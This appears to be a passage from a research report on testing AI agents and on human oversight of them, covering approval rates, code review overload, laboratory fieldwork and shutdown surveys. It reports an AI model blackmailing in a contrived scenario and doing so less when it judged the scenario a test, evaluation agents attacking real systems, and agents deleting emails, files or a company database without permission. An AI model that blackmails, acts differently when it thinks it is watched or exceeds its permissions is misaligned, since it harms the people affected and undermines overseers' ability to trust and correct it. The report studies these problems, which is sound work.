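A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Anthropic examined this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was a test or real. In 500 runs, it said the scenario was a test 64.8% of the time and blackmailed in 6.5% of those cases. It said the scenario was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those cases. In the remaining runs, it did not commit to either answer.

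This seems to suggest that tests underestimate misconduct. But Anthropic did not assign the model's opinion at random. The model might have called the scenario real more often in runs where it was already inclined to act, and its stated opinion may not be what it acted on. The overall rate is also revealing. The two groups contribute

0.648 × 0.065 + 0.214 × 0.551 = 0.16,

so the model blackmailed in at least 16% of all runs, and in at most 30% even if it did so every time it was undecided. Without the question, the rate had been 86% or 96%, depending on the version. Merely asking the model to consider whether it was in a test seems to have prevented most of the blackmail.

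Awareness of being tested also complicates the AISI experiment. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, Järviniemi and colleagues found the most awareness in the Claude 4.5 family. A goal conflict up to doubled the odds that these models would remark that they were in a test, so it may have both tempted them and made them suspicious. The experiment underestimates the temptation if suspicion made them more careful, and overestimates it if suspicion made them treat the scenario as fiction and play a part.

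AISI considers its agents' awareness that they were in a simulation the main limitation of its September results. In July, its agents were acting on the real internet, but AISI cannot yet establish when they knew this. AISI has built a tool that simulates workplaces more realistically, which should make tests harder for agents to recognise.

Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reviews misconfigured tests which show that a model's actions can be harmful even when it believes it is in a test. An investigator would want to know about that belief, but the organisations the model attacked needed protection whatever it believed.

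### From contrived scenarios to real use

Anthropic designed the scenario behind the 96% blackmail rate to produce blackmail, and in 2025 it knew of no such case in real use, so the rate is not a forecast. The July runs are better evidence that dangerous conduct can occur without a scenario written to provoke it, because AISI set a hacking challenge and did not expect its agents to act against members of the public. But those runs had no classifiers, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

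Milder misconduct does occur in ordinary use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, collected nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026). Some models deleted emails or files without permission. Reported cases rose fivefold over the period, but incident counts like this one do not show whether the risk per use rose.

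A firm choosing an agent needs a test under its own conditions, with the permissions, instructions and safeguards it will use. OpenAI saw a hundredfold reduction in preliminary experiments with product instructions and software, which suggests how much such conditions could change the result. If the same reduction applied to Astra's 29.2%, about three runs in a thousand would still end in a completed attack. That rate might be tolerable for an agent that can only draft letters, but not for one that can publish software.

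## Records and surveys of oversight at work

People who supervise AI agents leave records when they approve an action, interrupt a job or comment on the work. Unlike experiments, these records cover ordinary work. Most come from software development, where agents are already common and the tools log nearly everything. But a log of what overseers did rarely includes what they should have done, so it is weak evidence of how well they supervised.

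### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used it in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

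Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rates alone do not establish it. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns and new users interrupt half of those, which gives the 5%. Experienced users would reach 9% if they caught nine mistakes in ten, or if they still caught only half but gave the agent harder work, on which it went wrong in 18% of turns. People who complete 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

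Users interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. A user who stops a slow agent has control over it but may not be checking it for harm.

Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence that their trust was justified, because it includes a measure of results. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and an agent can finish a task while damaging something else.

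Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. The company uses these figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. The 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer could approve 99.9% of requests.

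### When output grows faster than review

Programmers usually submit their work as *pull requests*, sets of changes that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before the changes enter the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

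The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table below converts these shares into numbers, assuming the higher shares applied in early 2025. There were 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025.

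| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The reviewers were like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, who keeps the right to refuse proposals but has less time to learn about each one.

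This did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop, but note that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The records also do not show whether a reviewer who added nothing had read the code carefully or never opened it. The company had no limits on its AI spending and a public target to meet, so other firms may see smaller changes.

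Even a person's review comment may be partly the work of AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it generate review comments while they stayed involved. This help might make reviewers better informed, but it also makes their judgement less independent of the systems they are checking.

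Other developers report similar pressure. Of the 239 respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said more pull requests had needed review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. If so, an organisation could close much of the gap by reviewing more of those people's pull requests.

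### Delegated discretion

A reviewer can read the code an agent has written, but often has more trouble telling how the agent reached a result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society report, Passi and Singh (2026) examine this problem through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A team there gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, then studies their results and logs.

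Passi and Singh distinguish delegating an action from delegating *discretion*, the judgement about how to carry out the task. An old maintenance script at the wholesaler would have had no discretion, because a programmer would already have decided what counted as a duplicate. The agent had to decide that itself, so someone supervising it would need to check its method as well as its deletions.

In one laboratory task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists thought the agent had succeeded until they reviewed its steps.

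Another error involved the timing of the flies' leg movements. The programming language Python numbers list items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the graph looks plausible. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, relied on a few simple checks, such as whether the left and right legs alternated, but these would not necessarily reveal such a small shift.

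More complete records don't necessarily help overseers. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Reading all of them might take an overseer as much work as looking up the answer herself.

Overseers can also limit an agent's discretion in advance, but the laboratory team disagreed about how much of the method to specify. Sparse instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while detailed ones risked doing so much of the scientific work that a success would reveal little about the agent's ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions and cost more to run with detailed ones.

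Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention, which overlap with the conditions for control described earlier. They add that the builders of the agents they observed focused on intervention, through pause buttons and approval requests, and neglected the knowledge and observation that people need to use those features well. Claude Code's figures are consistent with this. Users objected far more often to plans, which set out how the agent would use its discretion, than to single actions, though some may have rejected a plan only because they had changed their minds.

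The fieldwork shows how oversight can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. The team's job was to test agents, so its members had more time and reason to inspect them than most users do. Even they accepted the result based on one fly at first, so a busier overseer would probably have missed the fault.

### Who can stop an AI system

Surveys cover more kinds of organisation than these records do, but they depend on what respondents know. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. Its *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could stop an AI system because of a security incident, and 32% believed they could do so within 60 minutes. Intelligibberish's *56% of Security Pros Can't Kill Their AI Systems* (2026) puts the sample at more than 3,400 professionals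 in fields such as auditing, cybersecurity and privacy.

The European results are similar. Lagonsin (2026), in *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds*, reports that 59% of 681 professionals did not know how quickly their organisation could stop a system, and 21% said theirs could do so within half an hour.

These answers do not mean that more than half of organisations have no way to stop their AI systems, because an auditor might not know how to do something that an engineer could do in a minute. But if the auditor is the first to notice a problem, not knowing could cause a serious delay. The more confident answers may also be wrong if nobody has tried to stop the system. A coding agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, so stopping it within an hour would have been far too slow.

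According to State of AI, a website that summarises a survey by the consultancy EY, 50% of AI governance leaders could halt an AI project on their own authority, while 42% needed the board or chief executive to intervene. This account is second-hand, and cancelling a project is different from stopping an agent that is already deleting records. However, a firm that reserves both decisions for its board will probably act too late in an emergency.

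There is less evidence on whether people intervene. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* describes a survey of technology executives by IBM, which sells AI products. Over a year, their organisations averaged 54 incidents in which an AI agent did something unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. About nine of these took more than four hours to contain. The average does not show how often people noticed the problem before it caused harm, or how many actions the agents took without trouble. A more useful survey would ask when the organisation last stopped an AI system, who gave the order and how long it took.

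### What a fall in interventions can mean

The wholesaler's manager might intervene less each month because she has good reason to trust the agent more, because she is tired, or because she has lost the skill to recognise a live account. Her intervention rate, like the override rate in Aghion and Tirole's model, does not show which explanation is right. The invented figures below assume that she intervenes only when the agent is wrong.

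| | Agent's error rate | Errors she catches | Intervention rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Later, with a better agent | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Later, with the same agent | 5% | 4% | 0.2% | 4.8% |

In both later cases, she intervenes in 0.2% of the agent's actions. Fewer errors get through than before if the agent is better, even though she has become less attentive, but more than twice as many get through if the agent is unchanged.

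The remedy is again to plant known errors, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Anthropic tried a version of this with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

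Fatigue would produce such a decline, and lost skill is unlikely to explain a change within one session. But Anthropic does not report placing the dangerous command at random, so the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, which is another reason for an independent team to repeat the test.

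Planted errors measure the manager's attention, but the firm also needs to know how often the agent is wrong, which experts could estimate by checking a random sample of approved work. If the agent's error rate had fallen and few errors were getting through, the manager's trust would be justified even if she caught a smaller share of planted ones. The firm could test for fatigue by planting errors at random times and seeing whether she catches more after a break. It could test for lost skill by asking her to sort some records without the agent and comparing her accuracy with earlier results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a similar test for AI research, called *comprehension audits*, to check whether people still understand work that AI systems have automated.

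Someone must make sure that planted errors cannot do real damage if the overseer misses them. Frequent planted errors may also make her more alert than usual, so the test would overstate her normal performance, though a firm might welcome the extra attention. Small tests give imprecise results. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, the firm would need about 95 planted errors in each period. A company with hundreds of developers could manage that in a few weeks, but a wholesaler with one manager might need most of a year.
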